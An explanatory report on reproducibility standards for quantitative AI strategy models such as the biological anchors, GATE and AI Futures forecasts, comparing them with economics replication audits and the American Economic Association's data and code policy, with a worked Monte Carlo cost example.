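# Reproducibility standards for quantitative models used in AI strategy and prioritisation

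## The models and what it means to check one

Quantitative models in AI strategy are spreadsheets and computer programs that turn assumptions about AI into a number people can use to make decisions, such as the year by which machines may do most research, or the cost of training one more researcher. A reproducibility standard specifies what a model's maker must release so that an outsider can check that number. Economics journals have had such standards for decades, but groups working on AI strategy largely decide for themselves what to release.

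The models come in three kinds. A forecast of AI progress estimates when systems will reach some level of ability. Many forecasts start from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The forecaster extends the trend in time horizons and adjusts it for computing power, staff and the help that AI gives to its own developers. A cost-effectiveness estimate divides the cost of a grant by the good the funder expects from it, so that the funder can compare unlike grants. A government estimate gives a figure for what a policy will save or cost, or for the size of the problem it addresses. Examples are a British estimate of savings from digital public services and a US Senate staff estimate of the jobs AI could replace.

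Any of these can be a Monte Carlo model, in which the modeller gives a range for each input instead of a single value. The program draws a random value from each range, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results.

### Which models outsiders can see

It is easy to suppose that such models rarely leave the organisation that built them. For several of the best-known forecasts this is wrong.

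Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the "biological anchors" report in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train the equivalent of a human brain and reached a median date of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In his Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept the idea of a computing requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of AI research. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, hosts the code for that model. Epoch AI's own model, described in *GATE* (2025), extends the loop to the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants, built one set of models for its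 scenario *AI 2027* and replaced them in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model.

| Model | Producer | Decision it serves | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | How soon a funder should expect transformative AI | Report, input estimates, the calculation itself |
| Full Takeoff Model | Tom Davidson; code at Epoch AI | How long society would have between early and full automation | Formulas, inputs in a spreadsheet, code |
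| GATE (2025) | Epoch AI | How policymakers and economists should plan for automation | Formulas, solution method, inputs with reasons, interactive version |
| AI 2027 models (2025) | AI Futures Project | How soon to prepare for full automation of coding | Code and parameter files |
| AI Futures Model (2025, revised 2026) | AI Futures Project | The same, and how fast progress runs afterwards | Explanation of the model, adjustable inputs, interactive version |
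| Cross-cause model | Rethink Priorities, a research organisation | How to divide money between global health, animal welfare and existential risk | Interactive version with adjustable inputs |
| AI grant records | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Which AI projects to fund | Recipient, amount, short statement of purpose |

The Full Takeoff Model is the easiest to examine. Following the instructions in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, a user can copy a spreadsheet of inputs, change any that look wrong and run the program on the copy. One command compares conservative, best-guess and aggressive values. Another runs a Monte Carlo simulation that treats those values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. A third runs a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much changing an input or a modelling choice affects the result. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of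 AI Takeoff Speeds* presents similar analyses on a web page beside a mathematical description. The Full Takeoff Model's code is public, but the repository opens with the words "Work in progress! I don't recommend looking at the code right now."

GATE is strong on provenance, the record of where an input came from (a dataset, a paper, a named person's judgement or a language model's answer). Epoch AI gives a default value and a reason for each main input. For example, it sets the computation needed to train a system that can automate every task at 10^36.5 operations, a rough central estimate from Cotra's report, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Readers can therefore see that a key input to this 2025 economic model is a judgement from 2020. AI Futures Project is just as open about its inputs. It bases only some of them on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses", which users of the website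 can overwrite.

Much less information is public about grants. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, lists its grants in a public database, and a typical entry gives the recipient, the sum and the purpose. An entry records the decision, but an outsider cannot use it to recompute a cost per unit of benefit, or even to tell whether the funder had calculated one.

The claim that these models are rarely public is therefore false for prominent forecasts, but it may or may not be true of the spreadsheets used inside foundations and ministries. Any list of well-known models is also biased towards public ones, because a spreadsheet that no outsider has seen is unlikely to become well known.

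### A training programme worked in full

Published formulas matter even when the arithmetic is trivial. Take a funder that is considering a $2 million programme to train 40 researchers. A share *s* of them stays in the field, for *y* years each. The cost of one year of research is then

2,000,000 / (40 × *s* × *y*) = 50,000 / (*s* × *y*).

If half of the researchers stay, for four years each, the programme buys 80 research-years at $25,000 apiece.

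The funder does not know *s* or *y*, so it turns the calculation into a Monte Carlo model. It draws *s* uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8 and *y* uniformly from 2 to 6, and assumes the two are independent. The midpoints are still 0.5 and 4, which give $25,000, but the mean of the simulated ratios is about $31,700.

The mean cost can be calculated directly, without a simulation. Because *s* and *y* are independent, the mean of 1/(*s* × *y*) is the mean of 1/*s* times the mean of 1/*y*. For a uniform range, the mean of the reciprocal is the logarithm of the ratio of the endpoints, divided by the width of the range. That gives ln(0.8/0.2)/0.6, or about 2.310, for *s*, and ln(6/2)/4, or about 0.275, for *y*. Multiplying their product, about 0.635, by 50,000 gives a mean of roughly $31,700. This is higher than the central figure of $25,000 because the cost of a research-year can rise much further above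 that figure than it can fall below it. The cost is about $10,400 in the best case, which is $14,600 below the central figure, and $125,000 in the worst case, which is $100,000 above it.

Cost divided by *expected* research-years, meanwhile, is still 2,000,000/80, or $25,000. And the median of the simulated ratios is a third number, about $27,200.

All three figures are valid answers to the question of what a research-year costs on average. A funder that makes many similar, independent grants should probably use $25,000, because its total spending divided by its total research-years will end up near that figure. The mean of the ratios gives a programme that yields few research-years the same weight as one that yields many. But a reader who sees only an average cost of $31,700 can't tell which calculation the funder used, and if a rival programme reports $28,000, the choice of average can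 determine which programme gets the money.

### What checking can establish

Three of the terms used here come from the social sciences. The Institute for Replication, which organises reanalyses of published studies, defines them in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). A claim is computationally reproducible if the original data and code produce the reported numbers. It is robust if it holds under other reasonable analytical choices on the same data, and replicable if the finding recurs in new data.

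Other papers use these terms more loosely. In *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*, Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025) adopt similar definitions of reproducibility and replicability from the US National Academies, but note that economists also use "replication" to mean a new robustness check on the old data. They add a ten-level scale on which a result scores lower if it can be reproduced only from cleaned data than if it can be reproduced from the raw files. In the training example, the raw files might be survey answers from earlier graduates, and the cleaned data the two ranges. Someone who reproduces the $31,700 from the ranges has not yet checked how the funder derived "0.2 to 0.8" from the answers.

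A model in AI strategy needs three further properties. Its description is correct if the words and formulas match what the program computes. Its inputs are traceable if a reader can follow each one to its source. The model is accurate if its result turns out to be close to the true value.

A replication package is the data, code and instructions that let a stranger regenerate a result. In a rerun, the checker executes the author's own files again. In an independent rebuild, the checker writes the model afresh from its description and compares the results. A journal's data editor enforces its data and code policy and often has someone run the package before publication. If the owner cannot publish a model, certification may be an alternative, in which a trusted third party runs the model and states whether it returns the reported numbers.

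Expert review can expose a weak assumption in a model, but reading alone gives no evidence on whether the program returns the published figures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on GATE before its release, reports in *Comments from Ryan* that he spent about three hours reading and giving feedback, and that he skimmed or skipped some sections.

### How each property can fail alone

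Suppose the funder publishes that the mean cost of a research-year was $31,700 in 10,000 simulations, and that it approves the grant because it will pay up to $40,000. Suppose too that the ranges come from a survey anyone can download. In this example, any one of the six properties can fail while the other five hold.

A result is not computationally reproducible if the program draws new random numbers on every run and nobody recorded the seed, the starting value needed to generate the same numbers again. The simulated costs have a standard deviation of about $17,200, so the mean of 10,000 draws typically misses its long-run value by about $170. If the funder had printed $31,902, nobody could reproduce that exact figure, though the decision would be just as sound. Epoch's Direct Approach model, another forecast of when transformative AI arrives, has the same problem. Epoch AI lists the model's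 backend among its public repositories. But *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares Epoch's inputs with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament, warns that its results "can't be replicated directly" because they change each time they are regenerated. Averaged over five runs, the median is 2036 with Epoch's inputs, and 2065 and 2052 with two sets of inputs from the tournament. Random draws probably don't explain differences that large, so the failure to reproduce the exact figures is real but minor.

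A website that keeps changing makes a model's results harder to reproduce than a missing random seed does. In August 2026 AI Futures Project changed how its public model sets the requirement for full coding automation. The new version starts from how much AI speeds up programmers, and the time horizon became one option in a menu. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that the group also removed an approximation from the code because it would have made predictions too early. Anyone checking a December 2025 figure on the site will find a different calculation, unless the old version is still available to run.

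Only the description fails if the funder's page reads "programme cost divided by expected research-years" while the file averages the ratios. With the seed saved, a rerun returns $31,700 every time, so the mismatch goes unnoticed until someone independently rebuilds the model from the written description and gets $25,000. Both figures are under $40,000, so the decision stands. AI Futures Project found a bug of this general kind in its AI 2027 model, whose code anyone can run from uvafan's repository *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*. GATE has a subtler version of the problem. Its equations define the best possible path of investment, which a numerical search has to find. For some inputs the search goes wrong, and the program returns a number that the equations do not imply. Epoch AI advises users to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result jumps.

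The range "0.2 to 0.8" can't be traced if nobody wrote down where it came from. It may be a good range, but a critic can't examine the basis for it. The problem is milder for the estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that he drew on a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times; an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic, with an average of 4; and a private estimate of 1.7 by Greenblatt. Many models don't record their sources this well, but outsiders still can't check the private estimate.

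In November 2026, after studying Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving on a composite of benchmark tests at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. It judged that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the public version of METR's study omits the specific evidence for that judgement. AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward mainly because of this study, so outsiders have to take part of the case for the new forecasts on trust.

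The decision is not robust if the funder's ceiling is $30,000 instead of $40,000, because the grant then fails on the mean of the ratios but passes on the ratio of the means, though the data are the same and neither calculation contains an error. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports a far larger swing in the AI Futures Model. Changing one input can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That input governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Kwa then built a model with 8 inputs instead of 33 and no time horizon. Its median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, and he concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". The two findings are compatible because a looser claim, such as "in the 2030s if not before", can hold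 even if the exact year is sensitive to the inputs. It therefore makes little sense to call a model robust without naming the claim.

Only replicability fails if the funder follows a second group of graduates and finds that only 30% stay, again for four years. A research-year then costs about $41,700, which is over the ceiling. The first estimate may still be right for the first group. Something similar happened with Davidson's model. With his own settings, it gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do almost everything. According to AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model with the newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

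People care most about accuracy, but none of the other checks guarantees it. Even if two earlier groups of graduates agree on every figure, and the files, text and sources are all in order, the job market could then turn and the half who stay could leave after two years, making the true cost $50,000.

With its default inputs, GATE immediately assigns 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. A user who reruns the model and gets 20% has reproduced a result that Epoch AI itself considers unrealistic, according to its announcement of *GATE* (2025). Epoch presents the outputs as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and recommends the model for its qualitative patterns.

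The AI Futures Model was meant to be accurate. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the forecasters used METR's study to calculate a speedup of 1.7 times. One unlikely result does not prove the forecast wrong, and the 1.7 figure relies on METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The forecasters still treated the result as a miss and looked for the fault in their model.

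A modeller can test a forecasting model without waiting for events by backcasting, which means running the model over past dates and comparing its output with what happened. This may not be possible yet for models of AI speeding up its own development. Kwa wanted to backcast his own model but decided that it was probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025 and past data therefore contain almost none of the effect he was trying to predict.

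## Whether the files return the published numbers: audits in economics

Computational reproducibility is the simplest of these properties to test, since a checker needs only the author's files and a computer that can run them. Economists have tested it on batches of published papers since the 1980s, and they usually call a successful rerun a "replication".

### The early audits

Before anyone ran an audit, some editors hoped that competition would lead researchers to check each other's results. The *Journal of Political Economy* opened a section for short papers that confirmed or contradicted earlier results. Sabet (2023), in *Reproducibility and Data Policy for Small (Open) Journals*, counts six such papers between 1976 and 1999. An economist who reran a colleague's work earned little credit and risked looking unimaginative or hostile.

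From 1982 the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, which William Dewald edited until 1983, asked authors for their programs and data. *Replication in Empirical Economics* (Dewald, Thursby and Anderson, 1986) reports a two-year project that collected these files and tried to regenerate the published results. According to Sabet, 34% of the authors who had published before the new policy sent files, compared with 74% of those who came after it. The higher figure must come from the count in *Check the numbers* (2009), which reports that 68 of 92 authors supplied data or code, although all 92 had known when they submitted that the journal would ask. Only 8 of the 54 data sets that the auditors examined had adequate documentation. The most common problem was that the authors had not said precisely where their data came from.

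Later writers disagree on how many results Dewald and his co-authors regenerated. Chang and Li (2017), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, report 7 of 54 papers, or 13%. Sabet reports that they attempted only 8 articles and succeeded with 5, or 63%. The numerators are close, so nearly all of the gap comes from the denominators. Dewald and his co-authors concluded that inadvertent errors were common in published articles. They also noted that authors found their own mistakes while assembling the files, so requiring files may help even if nobody opens them.

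After the project, a new editorial team dropped the policy and threw away the floppy disks that held the archive. The journal revived the archive in 1996, this time requiring authors to submit data and programs unless they convinced the editor that doing so was infeasible. McCullough, McGeary and Harrison (2006) tried to reproduce the published results from the archive without asking the authors for help, excluding papers that used proprietary data or software they lacked. They reproduced 14 of 186 papers, or 8%. The archive held data and code for only 62 of the 186, and they reproduced 23% of those. The 124 papers without files account for almost three quarters of the failures.

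The journal's editors adopted a few of the remedies that the three had recommended, but McCullough later reported in *Got Replicability?* (2007) that they had not worked. Other archives of the time did no better. *Do Economics Journal Archives Promote Replicable Research?* (2006) describes two journals that asked only for data and mostly received none, and the *Review* of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which archived both data and code but whose results could still rarely be reproduced. The finding about the *Review* is surprising because Dewald had moved to the bank in 1992 and, by Sabet's account, had introduced a check of every article before publication. Either the checks had lapsed or they did not keep the archived files in working order.

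In 2004, after McCullough and another economist had failed to reproduce most of one issue of the *American Economic Review*, its editor Ben Bernanke began to require data and code from authors. Other leading journals followed.

### One audit, six success rates

Andrew Chang and Phillip Li, economists at the US Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, examined papers from the years after that change and first published their results in 2015. They wrote down their method before they ran anything. From issues of 13 journals between July 2008 and October 2013, they took all 67 papers that estimated a model on US data alone and had a key result about gross domestic product. They looked for files in the journal's archive, then on the authors' websites, and then wrote to the authors.

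Chang and Li used what they call an "extremely loose definition" of success, to find the highest defensible success rate. If a paper estimated that a dollar of government spending raises output by two dollars, a rerun that gave anything above one dollar counted as a success, because the qualitative message was the same. Even under this definition, the rate depends on which papers are counted and whether authors' help is allowed. Six papers used only confidential data, two needed software that Chang and Li did not have, and seven that had failed from the instructions alone succeeded with their authors' help.

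| Papers in the denominator | Reproduced without authors' help | Reproduced with authors' help |
|---|---|---|
| All 67 | 22 (33%) | 29 (43%) |
| The 59 with open data and available software | 22 (37%) | 29 (49%) |
| The 38 of those with data and code in hand | 22 (58%) | 29 (76%) |

The 33% and 76% figures both describe the same replication attempts on the same papers. As the middle row shows, 30 papers failed even with help, 21 because they had no usable set of files and 9 because their files did not produce the result.

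Any comparison over time depends on which row is used. McCullough's team found success rates of 8% for all eligible papers and 23% for those with files, while Chang and Li got 37% and 58% under the same rules. Dewald's team found 13%, while Chang and Li got 76% under the rules they attribute to that team. So the files of around 2010 probably worked better than those of the 1980s and 1990s, but it is hard to say how much better, because Chang and Li defined success more loosely than McCullough's team and drew on different journals.

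### Why the later rates do not form a trend

Gertler, Galiani and Romero (2018), in *How to make replication the norm*, examined 203 empirical papers from leading economics journals, none of which relied on restricted data. They regenerated the tables from the cleaned data for 37% of the papers and from the raw data for 14%. Papers with no files counted as failures.

Fišar and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, organised a check of nearly 500 articles in that journal, which had begun to require data and code in 2019. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* summarises the result: more than 95% of articles could be reproduced when the data and software were accessible. Including articles with inaccessible data or software, the rate under the new policy is 68%. Fišar's team counted articles as reproduced if their results were fully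 or largely the same.

In *Computational reproducibility in finance* (2024), Pérignon and colleagues avoided the problem of missing data by working with 168 research teams that had each answered the same six questions from the same raw data. They reran the teams' code for the roughly 1,000 answers, and it returned exactly the same result 52% of the time. That is well below the 95%, but an exact match is a much stricter test than a largely similar result, and no journal had screened the code.

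The uneven rise in these rates over the years means very little. Which rate to use, and whether to allow help from authors, depends on what one wants to learn. A reader who wants to know the chance of being able to verify a paper should count missing files as failures. For a researcher who already has the package, the relevant rate is the one among papers with files. Reproducing a result with the authors' help shows that somebody can regenerate it, but a stranger trying ten years later may find that the authors have changed jobs, lost the files or died.

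### The 2026 audit

The Institute for Replication's audit, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is the best recent evidence on leading journals. It covers 110 articles from 2022 and 2023, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, from 12 journals that require authors to share data and code. Small teams checked 83 of the articles through "replication games", one-day events for which each team picks an article beforehand from a shortlist of about five. The teams generally kept working long after the event. The institute's board found checkers for the other 27 articles.

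Each team scored its article on the ten-level scale described earlier. The institute counted an article as computationally reproducible if it scored 5 or 10. Level 5 means that the cleaned data reproduce the published numbers but the authors supplied no raw data. Level 10 means that the numbers can be reproduced from the raw data. More than 85% of the articles met this standard. In the rest, part of the data or code was missing, the code did not run, or it gave different numbers.

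Two rules raised the pass rate. When code failed because of a wrong file path, a missing add-on package or a software requirement, the checkers fixed it and did not record a failure. They also scored only the claims they had chosen to investigate. Both rules are sensible for testing whether a competent person can get the main numbers out of the package, but they would be too generous for testing whether it works as delivered.

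It is less clear how many of the checks started from raw data. The main text of *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports that about 30% of papers had raw data and cleaning code, while the methods section reports that about 45% of packages had raw data and complete cleaning code. On either figure, the checkers of most articles started from data that the authors had already processed.

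The institute calls its rate an optimistic upper bound, and the sample supports this. According to its table of journals, 92 of the 110 articles came from journals that run the package themselves or pay someone to do so, so most had passed a similar test before publication. Articles with publicly available data are also over-represented, because teams could not easily work on the others.

For contrast, the institute's director, Abel Brodeur, looked through four 2022 volumes of the *Journal of Development Economics*, which also had a mandatory policy. According to the supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, 13 of the 75 studies reported confidential data, 14 linked to a replication package, one gave code and directions to the data, and 47 gave nothing or offered the files on request. Fewer than a quarter of the 62 studies without confidential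 data came with a package. When Brodeur wrote to the authors who had not supplied a package, seven sent one. Some had never heard of the policy, and a few were surprised to learn that the files they had sent to the journal had not appeared.

### How well the estimates held up

After the rerun, the teams tested robustness, for example by adding a control variable, dropping outliers or measuring the outcome differently. The institute then looked at estimates that were originally statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than one time in twenty. These estimates stayed significant and kept their direction in 72% of the reanalyses (71% in economics and 78% in political science).

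How often estimates survived depended heavily on what the team changed. The rate was 78% when it changed the main explanatory variable, 64% when it changed the sample, and only 45% when it changed how the outcome was measured. With new data the rate was 87%, higher than for nearly all the reanalyses of the old data. That comparison is weak evidence, because only 15 of the reports used new data, presumably where it was easy to get.

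The median re-estimated effect was 99% of the size of the original, and only about 6% of effects changed direction, so the 28% figure should not be read as the share of findings that are false. An estimate that barely reaches statistical significance can lose it after a trivial change, and many of the published estimates were that close. The institute found a cluster of results just past the threshold, which is a usual sign that authors or journals favour significant findings, and the cluster was gone in the reanalyses. Only three studies lost all their significant results.

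The 72% figure may also be too high. The institute gave its database to six groups of analysts, who separately examined whether robustness depended on who did the checking. In most of their estimates, more experienced programmers found less robustness. The rate would probably have been lower if experienced people had checked every article.

### Errors in files that run

A rerun shows only that the code repeats its earlier results. The institute's teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies (24%, which the paper rounds to about 25%). Almost any large package has some small defect, so this figure depends on what counts as an error. The institute left out what it calls trivial errors, such as wrong software versions, missing packages and broken paths, and counted errors that could have affected an article's claims. The 26 cases include minor errors as well as major ones, and many did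 not change the conclusion.

The most common mistakes were in control variables (10 articles) and the sample (8 articles). The serious cases included data sets with large numbers of duplicated observations, a treatment variable mislabelled for many or all observations, and code that used a different estimator from the one in the article. The institute thinks 25% is an underestimate, because its teams could not inspect cleaning code that the authors had left out.

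The journals' own checks would also have missed these errors, except by luck. A data editor's staff compare the package's output with the article but do not look for coding errors. Lars Vilhuber, the data editor of the American Economic Association, and his co-authors concede in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (2022) that packages may be "reproducible, but wrong". They argue that a complete package makes the mistake much easier for someone else to find.

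Some teams went further and recoded the analysis, either in other software or without looking at the original code. They found minor differences in 10 of 23 such exercises and major differences in 3.

A separate case is more alarming for anyone who runs simulations. One team ran the original code in a different version of R, a common statistical language, and about half of the main claims no longer held. A change in R 3.6.0 to the default way of generating random numbers was enough to cause this.

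### Whether data editors caused the improvement

Packages have become far more common. The institute drew ten empirical articles at random per journal and year, 1,150 in all, and found packages attached to 59% of those from 2014 and close to 90% of those from 2021–2023. Many of the journals appointed data editors during this period, which may explain the increase. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* offers one piece of direct evidence, which is that much of the improvement at these journals came in the first year after the appointment.

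This is the right comparison, because a slow shift towards openness should not cause a jump just when a particular journal appoints an editor. But the paper describes the jump only in words. With ten articles a year from each journal, a single article moves a journal's rate by ten percentage points. A journal may also rewrite its policy when it appoints an editor, which would make it impossible to separate the editor's effect from the policy's.

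The timing of the overall rise from 59% to 90% is a further complication, because about two thirds of it had happened by 2017, before the American Economic Association began checking packages. Between 2014 and 2017 the share of articles with packages rose from 23% to 67% in political science and from 72.5% to 85% in economics, or to 80% overall when weighted by the number of articles drawn from each field. The Association, which publishes five of the 12 journals, appointed its first data editor in 2018 and began to run packages before publication in 2019, according to Vilhuber and colleagues. Those checks therefore cannot explain the earlier rise in economics.

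A comparison across journals in 2023 suggests instead that the effect is real. Nine of the journals had a data editor or an outside body doing the same job, and three did not: the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *American Political Science Review*. The supplement compares their packages.

| Share of articles in 2023 with | Data editor | No data editor |
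|---|---|---|
| A link to a package | 96% | 77% |
| Complete analysis code | 93% | 77% |
| Complete cleaning code | 82% | 57% |
| Complete raw data | 42% | 23% |

The three journals without an editor are among the most prestigious in their fields, so prestige cannot explain the gap. But three journals is a small sample, and the difference in raw data could be due to chance.

All of these figures measure whether the files are there. The most telling figure on whether they work is informal. Sabet reports that in July 2023 Joan Llull, then newly appointed as data editor of the Econometric Society, remarked that around 60% of the packages authors submitted would not reproduce the results before his team had verified them. These authors were submitting to top journals and knew that somebody would run their files. Llull's figure allows a comparison of the same papers before and after checking,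 which a comparison between journals cannot provide. However, his failures may include broken file paths of the kind that the Institute for Replication repaired and did not count as failures, and authors may be careless because they expect a check.

The evidence is mixed on whether journals improve reproducibility by requiring files without checking them. Chang and Li reproduced 59% of papers from journals that required files and 21% from journals that did not. Most of that gap arose because they obtained files for 83% of the papers under a requirement and 42% of the others. Vilhuber and colleagues say the American Economic Association's first policy, from 2004, made packages more available but not necessarily more reproducible. At the *Journal of Development Economics*, most authors ignored the rule. These findings suggest that a requirement gets some authors to hand over files, but that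 somebody has to run the files before readers can count on them to work. This is a reasonable inference rather than a measured effect, because no journal has randomly assigned its articles to be checked or left alone.

### What carries over to AI strategy models

The main lesson for a group that publishes a forecast is that posting code does not ensure that others can regenerate the result. If most packages fail when they first reach a leading economics journal, there is little reason to expect better from a small research group that isn't required to have an outsider run its files. A colleague could find most of the trivial faults by running the files on a clean computer. The older audits are a closer parallel for funders that publish no model, because missing files were most of the problem in those audits.

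The accident with R can also happen with Monte Carlo models. Recording the seed is not enough if a later version of the software produces different draws from the same seed. The change would be harmless in the training programme, but it could matter a great deal in a model whose answer depends on rare draws.

The percentages from these audits do not carry over to models used in AI strategy. An editor can refuse to publish an article until its replication package works, but nobody has that power over a forecast on a website. The audits also mostly covered papers that estimate an effect from data, such as a policy's effect on employment. Chang and Li excluded papers whose models were wholly calibrated, meaning that the modeller sets the parameters instead of estimating them. The 2026 audit did include a few papers in which the natural test was to alter a model's parameters, but the results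 of such tests often could not be compared directly with the originals. GATE, the AI Futures Model and most cost-effectiveness estimates resemble these model-based papers much more than a study of employment.

When an economist's code reproduces the published estimate from raw survey files, the checker has traced the number to something that people outside the project observed. The inputs of an AI strategy model may be only a few guesses. If the guesses are public and the code runs, the model could get full marks on the ten-level scale, since the guesses are its raw data. A perfect score would then be easier to get than in economics, and it wouldn't show that the result is based on observations.

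The 72% is no guide either, because the data in the audited papers stay fixed, which limits how far a reasonable critic can push an estimate. When an input is a judgement, a critic can replace it with another judgement, and the result can move much further, as it does in the AI Futures Model. The economists' result does suggest that sharp thresholds are fragile, since the median effect hardly moved and yet more than a quarter of the significant findings stopped being significant. A funder's ceiling on the cost of a research-year is also a sharp threshold.

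## What a replication package must contain

The current version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, from February 2026, applies to any paper with "empirical work, simulations, or experimental work". Authors must supply the data, the code and the details of the computation before final acceptance. An economist who submitted an AI forecast to one of the Association's journals would have to comply.

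The policy follows the *Data and Code Availability Standard*, a list of 16 short rules. Data editors from the Association, the Royal Economic Society and three other journals launched the standard in December 2022 so that authors would meet the same requirements at each journal (AEA Data Editor, *Launching DCAS*, 2022). Such agreement is still unusual. *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (2026), which covers multiple disciplines, lists the lack of harmonised standards among the obstacles to reproducibility.

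### The journals' rules

Six of the rules concern data. Authors write a data availability statement, which explains how an independent researcher could obtain the original data, at what cost and after what delay. The Association requires the statement even when all the data are in the package, so that readers know where the files came from. Authors must include their raw data unless a trusted archive already holds the exact extract they used or they have a valid reason to withhold them, such as a confidentiality agreement. They should include the cleaned data too, unless a user can rebuild them from the raw files in reasonable time. According to the AEA Data Editor's *DCAS v1.0 Compliance Self-Assessment* (2023), cleaned data alone are not enough if the authors could have shared the raw data. The other data rules call for common file formats, an explanation of every variable and a citation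 for every data set. An offer to send data "upon request" generally doesn't count if the authors decide who gets them.

Authors must also include the programs that turn raw data into cleaned data, even if the raw data are secret, and the programs that produce the results. They must supply the code in a form that software can run, which rules out a PDF of a Python program.

A guide called a README accompanies the files. It lists the contents, software versions, hardware and expected running time, gives every step needed to run the code, and shows which program produces each table and figure. It must also identify anything the authors left out. Authors who ran surveys or experiments add their questionnaires or instructions and, where relevant, document ethics approval and trial registration.

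The package needs a licence that lets strangers use the files for replication. The FAQ for the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* suggests the Creative Commons Attribution licence for data and the modified BSD licence for code, both of which permit almost any reuse.

Finally, the authors deposit everything in a trusted archive. *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* (Vilhuber, 2025) rules out ordinary websites and GitHub, because an owner can change or delete what is there. Authors can still develop their code on GitHub, but they have to deposit a frozen release in an archive such as Zenodo. Many public AI forecasting models would fail this rule as they stand. The code for the AI 2027 models, for example, is in a GitHub repository.

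### From conditional acceptance to deposit

The Association checks a package only after an editor has conditionally accepted the paper. The authors upload their files and send the editorial office a form giving the files' location. The office passes the case to a lab at Cornell University's Labor Dynamics Institute. Vilhuber and colleagues describe how trained undergraduates do most of the checking there.

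The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow* divides the work into three parts. In the first, the student reads the README, without running anything, to work out whether the lab can get all the data, the software and enough computing power.

In the second part, the student first reads the code and uses the AEA Data Editor's template, *Validation and Replication results*, to link every table, figure and stand-alone number in the text to the line that produces it. The student then runs the code, which "almost always involves some debugging", records every repair, even trivial ones such as a misspelt file name, and runs the repaired package again from top to bottom. If the debugging takes too long, the package goes back to the authors.

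In the third part, the student compares the output with the manuscript. The lab expects every number to match to the last decimal unless the README explains the differences. The template counts a reproduction as full if at most a few numbers differ, and only insignificantly, partial if more than 25% of the programs or numbers differ, and failed if the student could generate less than 25% of them. A package with some confidential data also counts as partial, so a partial rating does not always mean the authors did something wrong.

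The data editor then accepts the package, accepts it with small changes, asks for larger changes and a new check, or refers the paper back to the journal's editor because the problems cast doubt on its results. This last outcome is extremely rare, and as of 2024 it had never led to rejection. The AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* adds that no paper had gone back to its referees. The check works mainly by delaying papers, which cannot move on to copy-editing until the data editor is satisfied. By April 2025, according to Vilhuber, the office had written 4,440 reports on 2,389 manuscripts, nearly two per manuscript. Once the package passes, the Association publishes it as the version of record.

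About a dozen times a year, the American Economic Association's data editor asks an outsider to run a replication package, for example because the editor's lab cannot get the data. The association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires the outsider to rely on the README alone and take no code or instructions from the author. Anyone checking an AI strategy model should adopt this rule, because a modeller who answers questions during the check can fill gaps that would stop a later user.

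Authors can find many of a package's faults themselves. The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your code for computational verification* recommends running the package in a container, a sealed software environment with a fixed version of each program. Authors who cannot install one can use SIVACOR, a website that runs the code in a container and returns a certified copy, which the data editor does not need to run again.

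### The ten-level scale

The categories full, partial and failed are coarse. Brodeur and colleagues use a ten-level scale, also adopted for the 2026 audit, that separates what a package contains from what happens when someone runs it.

| Level | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | No data or code |
| 2 | Some or all of the code, no data |
| 3 | Part of the cleaned data and analysis code |
| 4 | All the cleaned data and analysis code, but the results do not come out |
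| 5 | The cleaned data give the published results |
| 6 | Some cleaning code as well, but no raw data |
| 7 | All the cleaning code, but no raw data |
| 8 | All the cleaning code and some raw data |
| 9 | Everything is there, but only the cleaned data give the results |
| 10 | Everything is there, and the raw data give the results |

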